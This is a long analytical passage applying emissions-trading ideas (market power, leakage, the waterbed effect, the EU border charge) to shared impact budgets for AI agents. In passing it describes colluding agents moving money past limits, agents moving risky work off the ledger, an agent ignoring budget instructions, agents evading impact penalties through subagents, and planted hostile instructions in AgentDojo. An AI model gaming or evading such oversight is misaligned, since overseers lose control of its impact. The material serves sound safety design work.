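One reason is market power. Suppose the bakery starts with all 100 hours and the other two customers can only accept or refuse its price. At €187 it would sell 93 hours. If it sells only 76, the price rises to €206. The bakery gains about €570, but the three customers together, including the bakery, lose about €1,000.

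If the bakery starts with 50 hours instead, it holds back only about 4, and the joint loss is under €100. The distortion disappears if it starts with the 7 hours it would end up with, since it then has nothing to buy or sell. Hahn's (1981) thesis analysed market power in permit markets, and California and Québec now limit how many allowances one company may hold.

Transaction costs are another reason. If each hour traded costs €50 in negotiation and checking, customers that start with equal shares stop trading at about 11, 33 and 56 hours. The hotels don't trade at all. If trading costs more than €173 an hour, all the customers keep what they started with. Agents could negotiate in seconds at almost no cost, but someone would still have to check that the seller had the hours and that the buyer's charges were honest.

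Trading can also move pollution to a place where it does more harm. This matters for soot, which does more harm beside a school than in a desert, but not for carbon dioxide. Montgomery considered a separate licence for pollution at each place where people are affected. Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) explain that this is difficult in practice because regulators need a market for each pollutant at every monitoring site, and a factory whose smoke reaches several sites must buy permits in several markets.

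Montgomery's simpler alternative was a licence to emit. Krupnick and Oates object that such licences produce the cheapest outcome only if the initial allocation meets an extremely restrictive condition that sometimes cannot be met. So when harm depends on location, regulators may not be free to choose the initial shares for fairness or political support.

Holland and Moore (2012), in *Market Design in Cap and Trade Programs*, say that a regulator should block an individual trade if it adds more harm than it saves in costs. Suppose a unit of budget is worth €80 more to an agent that edits patient records than to one that edits a marketing list, but a mistake in the patient records does €200 more harm. If the marketing agent sold the unit to the patient-records agent, the net loss would be €120.

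Checking every trade is expensive for regulators, so they usually define broad classes of permits. RECLAIM, the Los Angeles emissions market, has a coastal and an inland zone. Because the wind usually carries pollution inland, inland companies may buy credits from either zone, but coastal companies may buy only coastal credits.

A ledger for agents can handle this more easily, because it can check which database an action will change. If a mistake in patient records does three times the harm of one in a marketing list, the ledger can deduct three times as many units, and agents can then trade units one for one. This weighting isn't enough if harm rises steeply when it is concentrated. Ten hours of repairs spread over ten clinics may be a nuisance, but the same ten hours at one clinic could close it for a day, so the ledger would also need a separate limit for each clinic.

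### When agents should trade

Trading makes sense only if the principals share whatever the limit protects. The records company's 100 hours come from its own staff. If it sold 20 of them to another firm, that firm's agents would damage their own firm's records, which the seller's staff couldn't help repair. The hosting provider's customers can trade because the same recovery team repairs all their mistakes.

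When all the agents have one principal, it can assign their shares without a market. If there are too many agents for one planner, it can calculate the shares as a market would. *Decentralized Chance-constrained Finite-horizon Optimal Control for Multi-agent Systems* (Williams and Ono, 2010) does this for a shared limit on risk. A central program sends the agents a price for risk, each agent calculates how much risk it would use at that price, and the program adjusts the price until the total matches the limit. The result is exactly the same as with central planning, and the central program typically uses less than 0.1% of the computing time.

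The coordinator in the records job could divide its 100 hours the same way, without anyone having to own, buy or sell anything. At a price of 0.25 points an hour, the three subagents would ask for 4, 16 and 36 hours, which leaves 44 unused. At 0.15 points, they would ask for 11, 44 and 100, which is more than the total available. At about 0.187 points, their requests would add up to 100.

However, the subagents need a reason to answer honestly. A subagent loses nothing by asking for all 100 hours unless the price is subtracted from its score. Even if the price is subtracted, a subagent with a faulty objective may sincerely ask for too much. The coordinator should therefore compare requests with what similar subtasks needed in the past and set a maximum share for each subagent.

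A real market is more useful when principals know things about their own work that they wouldn't tell a central planner, or that the planner couldn't check. It also needs enough participants that none can control the price, and differences in need large enough to cover the cost of trading. The hosting provider has only three customers, too few to prevent one from controlling the price, and trading from equal shares would gain them just €2,780 a month in total. The provider would probably do better to divide the hours by records held and review the shares every few months. With hundreds of customers whose needs changed from week to week, an auction followed by trading could be worthwhile.

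## Keeping one account when many agents act at once

A company can limit the impact of each action and the number of actions each agent takes per hour and still have no limit on the group's total impact. Unless somebody adds these limits up, the total depends on how many agents there are and whether they act at the same time.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mohammadi tested this in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line, can spend up to $50,000 per order, and has a limit on how often it can order. Their owner will tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses over a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps. During most steps, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order. For 50 steps, a price alert raises that chance to 1 in 20.

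At those rates, the agents propose about 24 orders while the market is calm and about 125 during the alert. A typical order is worth about $15,000, and the owner recovers three quarters of the money on average. With individual limits alone, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance, even though no agent broke a rule.

| Number of agents | Average loss with individual limits only (multiple of tolerance) | Average loss with a shared budget |
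|---|---|---|
| 10 | within tolerance | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

In the middle column, each agent adds about 5% of the tolerance, so twenty times as many agents cause about twenty times the loss.

If the owner instead divided the $250,000 equally and let each agent lose $5,000 a day, most agents couldn't place a single typical order, even on a day when the others bought nothing. The ledger charges 52 cents for every dollar of an order, to allow for poor recoveries, so $5,000 would cover an order of only about $9,600.

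### How the shared ledger works

Mohammadi's alternative is a balance that all the agents draw on. It works in four steps:

1. An agent proposes an action. Software outside the agent works out what type of action it is from the tool, the address it calls and the form of the request, and looks up the charge for its expected residual loss. The agent's own description of the action doesn't count.
2. The software checks the charge against three ledgers: one for the agent, one for the workflow it belongs to, and one for the tenant, the customer that owns the workflow. It refuses the action if, in any of the three, reserved units + committed units + the new charge would exceed the budget.
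3. If the charge fits in all three, the software reserves it in all three at once.
4. If the action goes through, the software confirms the reservation, and the reserved units become committed. If the agent abandons the action, the software cancels the reservation and the units become available again.

In the records job, suppose each of the three subagents may use up to 50 hours and the whole job may use 100. The merging subagent has used 10 hours and proposes a batch with a charge of 25. That fits its own limit, but the other two have already used 70 hours between them, so the batch would bring the job to 105 and the software refuses it. The individual limits add up to 150, which is safe only because the software also checks the job's ledger. Setting them this high means the coordinator doesn't have to predict which subagent will need the most.

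The check and the reservation have to be a single step. Otherwise two subagents could each see the same 25 free hours and both take them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of permission systems, describes another design with the same requirement, since its guarantee depends on the software deciding on one request at a time. The ledger also has to survive a crash and count a confirmation only once, even if the message arrives twice.

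As the balance falls, the software can become stricter, for example by delaying low-value actions or grouping requests for human approval. In the extreme case, it stops all outside actions.

Bookkeeping is fast when the ledger is held in one machine's memory. Reserving and confirming a charge this way took 2.6 microseconds in Mohammadi's test. A ledger that has to survive a power cut must also write every entry to disk, and one that covers several machines must wait for them to agree.

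### What the shared budget prevented and what it cost

With the shared budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance, which is consistent with a true failure rate of at most 1.3%. Losses averaged only 0.48 of the tolerance because the charges were about twice the average loss.

Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With information delayed by 50 steps, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, barely better than with individual limits alone. The alert lasted only 50 steps, so most of the orders had gone through by the time the breaker acted.

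In another test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million. Individual limits let all of it through, and total losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared ledger let through $459,000, and capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced that to $200,000.

This safety also meant lost work. The ledger approved all routine orders before the alert but only 14% of orders during it. If the alert was right and buying early would have saved money, the owner missed most of the saving. The budget was then empty, so the ledger also refused routine orders until the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored the work done after the alert to 93%. These approvals added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded separately as exceptions.

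A shared balance also lets one workflow use up the budget another needs. When a rogue workflow drew on the same budget, a well-behaved one completed only 48% of its work. A sub-budget of 60% of the total raised this to 89%, and the owner's overall limit still held.

Renewing the budget weakened it against slow campaigns. Over three periods, 72% of a hostile campaign got through because each period began with a full balance. An extra limit of 1.5 times the tolerance for all three periods combined either stopped ordinary work or made no difference. Routine orders alone use about 85% of the budget in a typical period, so three periods need about two and a half budgets. A company that adds a longer limit to catch slow harm should first estimate how much of it ordinary work will use.

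### Charges that are wrong at the same time

The ledger enforces the charges it holds, even if they are wrong. When Mohammadi halved them, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance, and nothing in the ledger showed it. Doubling the budget had almost the same result, 33%, because either change lets twice as many orders through. When the charges were four times too high, the error was visible because only 5% of the proposed value went through. In a test where colluding agents got their final transfers recorded as refundable, $1.0 million got through and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

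On a mix of refundable and final orders, accurate charges for each type of action let the agents do 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value did, and 1.7 times as much as the best single charge for all types. The second ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

Correlation can cause two problems. The first is that many agents act at once, which the ledger handles well because it adds up their charges whatever their reasons for acting. The second is that a single event makes every action do more harm than its charge covers. In one test, the price alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, so each dollar spent during the alert lost 75 cents on average, while the ledger still charged 52 cents. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, though the ledger showed a balance within budget.

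Raising the charges during the alert solved this only if the software detected the alert almost immediately. When detection came five steps late, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and detection ten steps late was no better than none. The records company would be even slower, since staff may take days to discover that a matching rule is faulty. Besides charging more from the start, the company could make the subagent wait after each batch until someone has checked a sample.

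Mohammadi acknowledges that much remains untested. The simulation didn't include refunds, so it probably overstates the lost work. It probably also overstates the safety, because its charges were derived from the simulation's own probabilities. It didn't test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling.

### Whether real agents act alike

The simulation assumes that agents respond together to a shared trigger. To test this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a message. In τ-bench, Mohammadi compared repeated attempts at the same 165 tasks and found that the effect depended much more on the task than on the individual run. The agreement was up to 198 standard deviations above what independent agents would produce. AgentDojo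 includes hostile instructions planted in material that agents read. For the 35 instructions with enough runs, an average of 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction produced the same outside effect, even though they were working on different tasks.

The τ-bench result is less surprising than it sounds, because most agents given the same refund task will process the refund. It doesn't show how often a company's agents face the same situation at the same time. The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence for a common trigger, since those agents had different jobs. Neither benchmark measures whether losses rise together, which was the harder problem for the ledger.

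In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations to measure how similarly they responded. After removing the part of each response that followed the gap between an asset's price and its true value, they found that the remaining parts were still correlated, and more strongly between more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, though seven models are a small sample.

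The effect on a group follows from a standard formula. If each of N agents has a variance of σ² and the average correlation between any two is ρ, then

variance of their average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In Ross and colleagues' data, the second term was about half of a single model's variance, so ρ was about 0.5.

Suppose 100 agents each use 0.8 hours of the repair budget on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 hours. Their total use averages 80 hours. If the agents are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 5 hours and will almost never exceed 100. If the correlation ρ between agents is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 35 hours, and a total that roughly follows a normal distribution exceeds 100 hours more than a quarter of the time. Repair work may be less correlated than trading, but a company that relies on high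 and low use cancelling out should measure the correlation first.

Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value. But when all the models saw the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

### Passing a budget down to subagents

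A shared balance works as long as every agent can reach the ledger. The other approach is to give each subagent its own part of the budget. The basic rule, stated in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), is that the shares an agent gives its subagents may not add up to more than its own share. If every agent that delegates follows this rule, adding subagents cannot raise the total.

Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the budget as a reserve and returning whatever a finished subagent didn't use. The records company might hold back 10 hours and give each subagent 30. If the copying subagent finishes after using 12, it returns 18, and the coordinator then has 28 hours for subagents that need more.

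They tested the rule on spending, with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The agents' shares never added up to more than the total budget. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software could count a call's tokens only after the call finished. Such an overrun is tolerable for tokens but would be much worse for side effects, where one call can delete a database, so the software has to reserve enough budget for the largest plausible impact before each call.

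In practice, budgets for agents often fail in simpler ways. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents built with 21 frameworks ran over their budgets. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for such failures, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are. In a wider set of 110 entries, which also includes missing features and requests for them, 27 involved an agent retrying repeatedly, and 11 involved several subagents spending at once.

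Khan reproduced the second problem with three subagents and a tiny budget, counted in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23 of these units, but the software estimated 31 as a precaution. Khan ran each setup 30 times.

| How the agents held the budget | Budget | Subagents that could proceed | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with separate check and deduction | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
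| Shared, with check and reservation in one step | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Divided equally beforehand | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided equally beforehand | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

In the first setup, all three subagents checked the balance before any had spent anything, so each found enough money. The 30 runs were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate the fault rather than measure how often it happens.

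The other rows show the drawbacks of caution. Two calls would have fitted in the budget of 60, but the shared ledger let only one proceed because their estimates of 31 each added up to 62. A second subagent could have gone ahead if it had tried again after the first call finished and the software had returned the unused 8 units. Dividing the 60 units equally gave each subagent 20, which was too little for any of them to start.

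### How a lost reply turns two payments into three

Correct shares can still lead to overspending if a message gets lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a coordinator has permission to make two payments and gives one to agent A and one to agent B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply never arrives.
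3. After a while, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back A's unit.
4. B receives that unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The agents have made three payments with permission for only two, although the balance looked right at every step. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the coordinator can't distinguish a failed payment from a slow one.

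Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep A's unit out of use until someone knows what happened. Every unit must always be in exactly one of six categories, so that

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

For the company's 100 hours, the ledger might look like this:

| Category | Meaning | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Free to use | 30 |
| In transit | Moving from one agent to another | 10 |
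| Reserved | Set aside for an action that no agent has sent | 5 |
| Quarantined | The action may have happened, but there is no proof either way | 25 |
| Committed | The action happened and the charge is final | 25 |
| Forfeited | The outcome is still unknown and the company has written the hours off | 5 |

The ledger can safely make reserved hours available again, because nothing has left the company. It can do the same with quarantined hours only if a trusted record shows that the action didn't happen and can no longer happen. If the action did happen, the ledger commits the actual charge and returns any excess. A timeout, a crash or the replacement of an agent doesn't show whether the action happened. Mohammadi suggests cancelling old reservations when the balance runs low, but this is safe only for actions that no agent has sent.

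A balanced ledger could still fail to record a payment, so Zhu and Wang add a second condition. Each real effect must correspond to exactly one entry, and the actual charges for settled actions plus the maximum charges for uncertain ones must not exceed the units issued.

Other designs contain parts of the same solution. *Agent libOS* (2026) deducts each charge from the budgets of the acting agent and every agent above it. It charges an uncertain action at its maximum unless a better measurement exists. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), if an agent asks twice for the same approved action, the ledger returns the existing record instead of issuing more budget.

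Merging branches of work can also create units by mistake. If the copying and merging subagents both pass their results to a reviewer and both report the same 20 hours left in the job, the reviewer must not conclude that it has 40. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, it gets hours only if another agent gives them up.

They also prove a limit on what any ledger can do when agents lose contact with one another. Suppose one unit remains, and it isn't assigned to either of two agents that can't communicate. If each must be able to use the unit whenever it alone needs it, each has to approve its own action without knowing whether the other needs the unit too. If both need it at once, they use two units when only one remains. An agent can continue while cut off only if it was assigned units in advance that no other agent may use. Other agents then can't use any it has left over until contact returns.

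The records company could combine the two approaches by using a shared ledger for normal work and assigning each subagent a few hours in case the ledger becomes unreachable. The subagents would best use those hours to stop in an orderly way.

Zhu and Wang tested a small version by killing its processes at awkward moments, and the limit held in all ten test cases. Their checks caught the timeout refund when they deliberately put it back in. The test version didn't move units between separate databases or merge branches. The guarantee also requires every action to pass through a trusted gateway that records it and enforces a maximum charge. A payment service may be able to do this, but no gateway can cap how long a repair takes.

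### A shared limit that companies can already use

Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, offers a shared limit on what agents use. In Docker's *Budget*, a developer names a budget, and all agents that list the name draw on the same money, tokens or working time. According to the documentation, separate allowances would let a job multiply its limit by creating more subagents.

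Docker's limit is simpler than Mohammadi's ledger, but weaker. The software checks the budget only between turns, so an agent can finish a turn that takes it over the limit. In Docker's sample message, a run stops after spending $0.0312 of $0.0300. If several agents are working in parallel, each could presumably go over by a turn. When a model has no listed price, the software warns the user but adds nothing to the total, whereas Mohammadi's ledger applies the highest plausible charge to anything it can't identify. Each new session also starts with a full budget, so the limit doesn't cover a company's agents as a whole.

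Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* instead advises developers to give each child agent the parent's remaining budget, but leaves them to build the mechanism. One method it suggests is putting the figure in the child's instructions, but an agent can ignore its instructions, as the PocketOS agent did. The advice is also safe only with Ye and Tan's rule, because otherwise each child could spend the parent's entire remaining budget.

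### What emissions monitoring and verification add

A ledger can prevent agents from spending the same unit twice, but it can't show that a unit represents an hour of repairs. Emissions trading handles the equivalent problem with a separate system called monitoring, reporting and verification. In the EU, a factory follows a monitoring plan that a public authority has approved. It usually calculates its emissions from the amount of fuel it burned and the carbon in that fuel, or measures them in the chimney. Once a year it reports the total, and an accredited outside verifier checks the report. A factory that hands in too few allowances for its verified emissions pays a fine of at least €100 per missing tonne and still owes the allowances.

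Factories settle their accounts months after they emit, without reserving anything beforehand. This works because they can buy allowances to cover a shortfall and because the fine costs them real money. An agent can't make up for deleting a database by buying permission afterward, so its actions have to be checked against the ledger before it takes them. The company still has to verify afterward whether the charges were right.

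The 25-hour charge for the batch of 2,000 merges was based on an assumed error rate of 2%. Staff could check 200 pairs chosen at random and expect to find about four errors. If they find twelve, the real rate is probably nearer 6%, which means about 120 wrong merges and 60 hours of repairs. The company should then correct the entry and raise the charge before the next batch. Without the sample, the ledger would continue to overstate the staff's available time by 35 hours.

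In Zhu and Wang's scheme, the best evidence comes from a service that keeps its own record of each action and can be queried later. A service that only issues receipts provides weaker evidence, because a lost receipt can leave units stuck in quarantine. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can show that its entries add up but not that they match what happened.

The US acid rain programme requires power plants to measure their emissions continuously and to fill any gaps with estimates when a monitor fails. The more often the monitor is out of service, the higher those estimates have to be, so owners have a reason to repair it. A company could similarly deduct more from an agent's impact budget when it uses a tool whose effects staff can't check, which would give the tool's developers a reason to keep better records.

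Who pays the verifier also matters. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited. These auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. In the records job, the manager of the repair staff, not the project's leader, should therefore choose the sample.

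## Effects that move to where nobody counts them

By checking a sample of merges, the company can tell whether it charged the right amount for them, but it won't find damage that the ledger doesn't cover. Suppose the 100-hour budget leads the merging subagent to send its hardest pairs of records to an outside data-cleaning service. The repairs in the ledger fall by 40 hours, while the service's mistakes, which nobody charges to the budget, cause 10 more hours of repairs. Economists call this leakage and measure it as

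leakage rate = rise in uncounted effects / fall in counted effects.

Here the rate is 10/40, or 25%, and the budget has prevented 30 hours of repairs instead of 40. At 100%, the budget would have prevented none, and above 100% it would have caused more repair work than it prevented. The rate is negative if limiting the counted effects also reduces the uncounted ones.

### How emissions move

The best-known form of leakage is relocation. If a European steelmaker has to pay for its emissions and a competitor abroad doesn't, the competitor can charge less and win customers. In the long run, the European firm may build its next plant abroad.

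Emissions can also move through fuel prices. When Europe burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) finds that this price effect usually causes more leakage from EU policy than relocation does, and that each makes the other worse. If fuel producers sell almost as much at the lower price, other countries will burn most of what Europe saves, and measures against relocation will achieve less.

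The third channel, the waterbed effect, works inside an emissions trading system. If the Netherlands closes a coal plant, the owner no longer needs its allowances and can sell them to a factory in another country, which then emits more. If the cap is fixed, these extra emissions cancel the whole saving. This doesn't happen under a carbon tax, because there are no allowances to sell.

A national policy can suffer from both problems at once. Perino, Ritz and Van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, combine them in one formula:

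fall in total emissions = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × fall in one country's emissions.

L is the share of an emissions cut that leaks to other countries in the same trading system while the carbon price stays the same. W is the share of the remaining cut that is lost because other emitters use the freed allowances. If a Dutch policy cuts power plant emissions by 10 million tonnes, L is 0.25 and W is 0.6, then imported electricity adds back 2.5 million tonnes and other emitters using the freed allowances add back 4.5 million. Total emissions fall by only 3 million tonnes.

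The EU's market stability reserve can lower W because the EU cancels some of the unused allowances that go into it. Under the rules in force in 2020, Perino and colleagues estimated a W of 0.21 for a cut made that year and 0.53 for one made in 2025, assuming the reserve would stop absorbing allowances in 2030. A cut that a government announces long in advance can have a W above 1. Firms expect allowances to be cheap later, so they save fewer now. The reserve then takes in fewer allowances and the EU cancels fewer, so total emissions rise.

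### What models predicted and what researchers observed

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), the latest systematic review, found 25 modelling studies with comparable leakage rates, which ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. The predicted rate fell by almost 5 percentage points for every additional tenth of the world's emissions a system covered. In one model, leakage through relocation and lost sales dropped from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Measures against leakage lowered the rate by about 9 percentage points, while the level of the carbon price made hardly any difference.

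Studies of real carbon prices mostly found smaller effects. Chen and colleagues pooled these studies and found no significant effect on international trade in goods. They also found no significant overall effect on emissions moving between branches of the same firm, although some regulated Chinese firms did shift emissions to unregulated sister companies. The clearest effect was on investment. Firms in the EU and in China's pilot schemes invested more in places without a carbon price, and in China they did so when the carbon price averaged about $5 a tonne.

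Two OECD papers estimate rates of carbon leakage. In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu used data on manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and found a median rate of about 3%. The average was 14%, because leakage was much higher in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* gives a rough estimate of 13% for cement and steel plants.

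These low rates don't show that the models were wrong. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, points out that carbon prices have mostly been low and that governments have protected the industries most at risk. Studies of individual firms also can't detect leakage through world fuel prices. So the evidence comes from fairly weak policies that included protection for industry, and it covers only some of the channels through which leakage can happen.

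Electricity is the most useful comparison for software agents, because a utility can buy power from another state without anyone moving a factory. In a model of California's carbon market, the leakage rate was 45%. Under a similar market for power plants in the north-eastern United States, researchers found a small but significant rise in coal-fired generation outside the regulated states, and a larger but much less certain rise in generation from other sources, mainly gas. An agent can send a task to another service even more easily than a utility can import power, so the low rates for steel and cement are a poor guide to how much an impact budget would leak.

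### Free allowances and Europe's border charge

The EU originally protected exposed factories by giving them most of their allowances free, roughly in proportion to what they produced. A firm that moved production abroad lost the free allowances for that production. But governments gave up the money they could have raised by auctioning the allowances, and steel stayed cheap enough that builders had little reason to use less of it.

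The EU is replacing this with the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the emissions from making imported goods. According to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), it has been fully in force since January 2026. It covers iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers make their first payments in early 2027, and the free allowances for these goods shrink every year until they end in 2034 (Science Media Center, 2025).

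The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) describes a model of what the charge might achieve at a carbon price of $100 a tonne.

| Policy | Fall in global emissions (million tonnes a year) | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU carbon price alone | 305 | 40% |
| With the border charge | 399 | 15% |
| With the border charge, and other countries respond | 691 | not given |

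In the first row, emissions inside the EU fall by 505 million tonnes, and emissions elsewhere rise by 200 million, about 40% of that cut. In the last row, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduce their own carbon prices to avoid paying the EU's. The figures depend on the model, and 40% is well above the average in Chen and colleagues' review. But if the model is roughly right, most of the benefit comes from persuading other countries to count their own emissions.

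The charge needs a lot of paperwork. *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the rules for verifiers, who must check emissions reports from plants outside the EU. Importers can also deduct carbon prices the producer has already paid abroad, so that no tonne is charged twice. Haas reports that the detailed rules for these deductions came out in November and explicitly include Turkey's new trading system (*EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, 2026).

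Many developing countries think the charge is unfair. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU is imposing its carbon price on others without their agreement, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*, by Böhringer, Dube and colleagues, also mentions a suspicion that such charges are really meant to protect domestic industry.

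The charge also has gaps. It applies mainly to basic materials, so a manufacturer can avoid it by importing a finished machine instead of the steel to build one. A foreign steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, without changing its total emissions. On 1 December 2026 governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

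### How an agent's budget leaks

Effects go uncounted when an agent passes work to a person or system that the ledger doesn't cover. This could be an outside service, another department's agent, or an employee whom the merging subagent asks to combine the doubtful pairs by hand. Work passed to a subagent inside the company is still counted if both draw on the same ledger. An agent may move work off the ledger without intending to evade the budget. If its score falls with every hour charged, handing over the risky work is the way to finish that lowers its score least.

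Exempting small effects causes leakage too. Chen and colleagues describe research in which size thresholds in trading systems pushed production towards unregulated firms that polluted more. If the company's ledger excluded anything under six minutes of repair work, an agent could cause 600 five-minute corrections, or 50 hours of work, without using any of its budget.

The fuel-price channel has a weaker counterpart. If the budget makes the agents more careful, the repair staff have a shorter queue and can fix other departments' mistakes faster, so those departments may become less careful. This is only an analogy, and the effect is probably small.

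The waterbed effect carries over almost exactly to impact budgets. Suppose all the agents share a fixed cap of 100 hours of repairs, and the company buys a better copying subagent that causes 15 fewer hours. The coordinator can give those 15 hours to the merging subagent, which uses them for riskier merges. The company gets more work done, but the damage stays at 100 hours. That may be what the company wants, since it had already decided that 100 hours was acceptable. If it bought the new subagent to reduce damage, it also has to lower the cap.

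Leakage and the waterbed effect are worse in combination. Suppose the agents are using all 100 hours when the merging subagent moves 10 hours' worth of mistakes to the outside service. The ledger now shows 10 free hours, and the other agents use them. The counted damage is still 100 hours, but the real total is 110.

To detect this, the company has to look beyond the ledger. It could compare total repair hours on everyone's timesheets, including those from departments without agents, before and after introducing the budget. Repair hours also change for other reasons, so it would need a similar department without a budget for comparison. Even then, timesheets won't show the harm to customers or other firms.

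Leakage can also be negative. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, regulated firms also cut emissions at sites the rules didn't cover. Similarly, if the budget leads the company to build a good tool for undoing merges, departments without a budget may start using it.

### Armstrong's argument about subagents

The principal's ledger counts a wrong merge the same whichever agent makes it, but a measure built into one agent's objective may not. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve various goals, so it is unclear how the penalty applies when another agent does the work.

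*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) explores this in a gridworld. A robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The closer it gets to a red button, compared with where it would be if it had done nothing, the larger its penalty. The red button stands for some power that the designer doesn't want the robot to gain. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so a robot working alone takes a long detour.

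A second robot could take the short route without causing any penalty, because the measure depends on how quickly the first robot could get the red button pressed, and the first robot hasn't moved. Adding the second robot's abilities to the measure would require defining a subagent, which is hard. Armstrong notes that a boulder rolling down the same corridor would work equally well, and that it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it tried.

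This works only if the first robot can't direct the second. If it could order the second robot to the red button, that would count as its own ability and the penalty would return. The second robot can pass the red button but can't press it, because the measure would register that the first robot only had to wait for the button to be pressed. Armstrong describes this as a change from a rule against gaining a power to a weaker rule against using it.

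The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it can remove even the weaker rule. An agent that does nothing gets no penalty, whatever another agent is doing on its behalf.

Subagents are the clearest example of a more general problem. An agent also looks less powerful if it restricts its own future choices. If the robot disabled its ability to turn while walking, it could take the short route itself, because it could no longer turn aside to the red button.

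Other measures hold up better. Armstrong reached the following conclusions about the inaction baseline, which compares the agent with a world where it never acted.

| What the measure penalises | Can an agent avoid the penalty through a subagent? |
|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Largely |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | No |
| Both gains and losses | Probably, but under more restrictions |
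| States that the agent can no longer reach (relative reachability) | No |
| Changes to a very long list of facts about the world ("twenty billion questions") | No |

An agent can't use a subagent to hide a loss of ability, because it would have to keep control of the subagent to maintain its own abilities. The last measure holds for a simpler reason: a broken vase is a changed fact no matter who broke it.

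In a companion post, *In theory*, Armstrong gives a general version of the argument, which assumes that the subagent knows what the first agent intends to do and that building the subagent takes a single action. In reality, building it would take many steps, any of which might cause a penalty, and Armstrong calls this the part of the argument most open to criticism. He shows that an agent can avoid the penalty in small examples, and reasons that a far more intelligent agent could probably avoid it elsewhere, since nobody has proved this impossible. The argument therefore shows that such a measure can miss a large effect, but not how likely a real agent is to exploit this.

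### Turner's revised penalty

The gap exists because an agent can become much better at its own task while its ability to achieve the goals on the designer's list stays the same. Turner responded by dropping the list and penalising the agent for becoming better able to do its own task. The agent can't gain this ability without changing what the penalty measures.

In its final version, the penalty for an action is

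λ × max(P(action) − P(nothing), 0) / (best score possible now − best score possible after doing nothing for one step).

P is the score the agent could still earn from the next step onwards, and λ is the penalty's weight. The formula leaves out what the agent earns immediately so that it doesn't penalise ordinary work.

Suppose the merging subagent could earn at most 100 points, and waiting a step would reduce that to 99. If it merges a batch for 1 point now, it can earn 99 afterwards, the same as if it had waited, so the penalty is zero. If it instead spends the step obtaining an administrator's password, it earns nothing yet but can still earn 100 afterwards, 1 point more than if it had waited. The penalty is then λ × 1/1 = λ, which is roughly the maximum.

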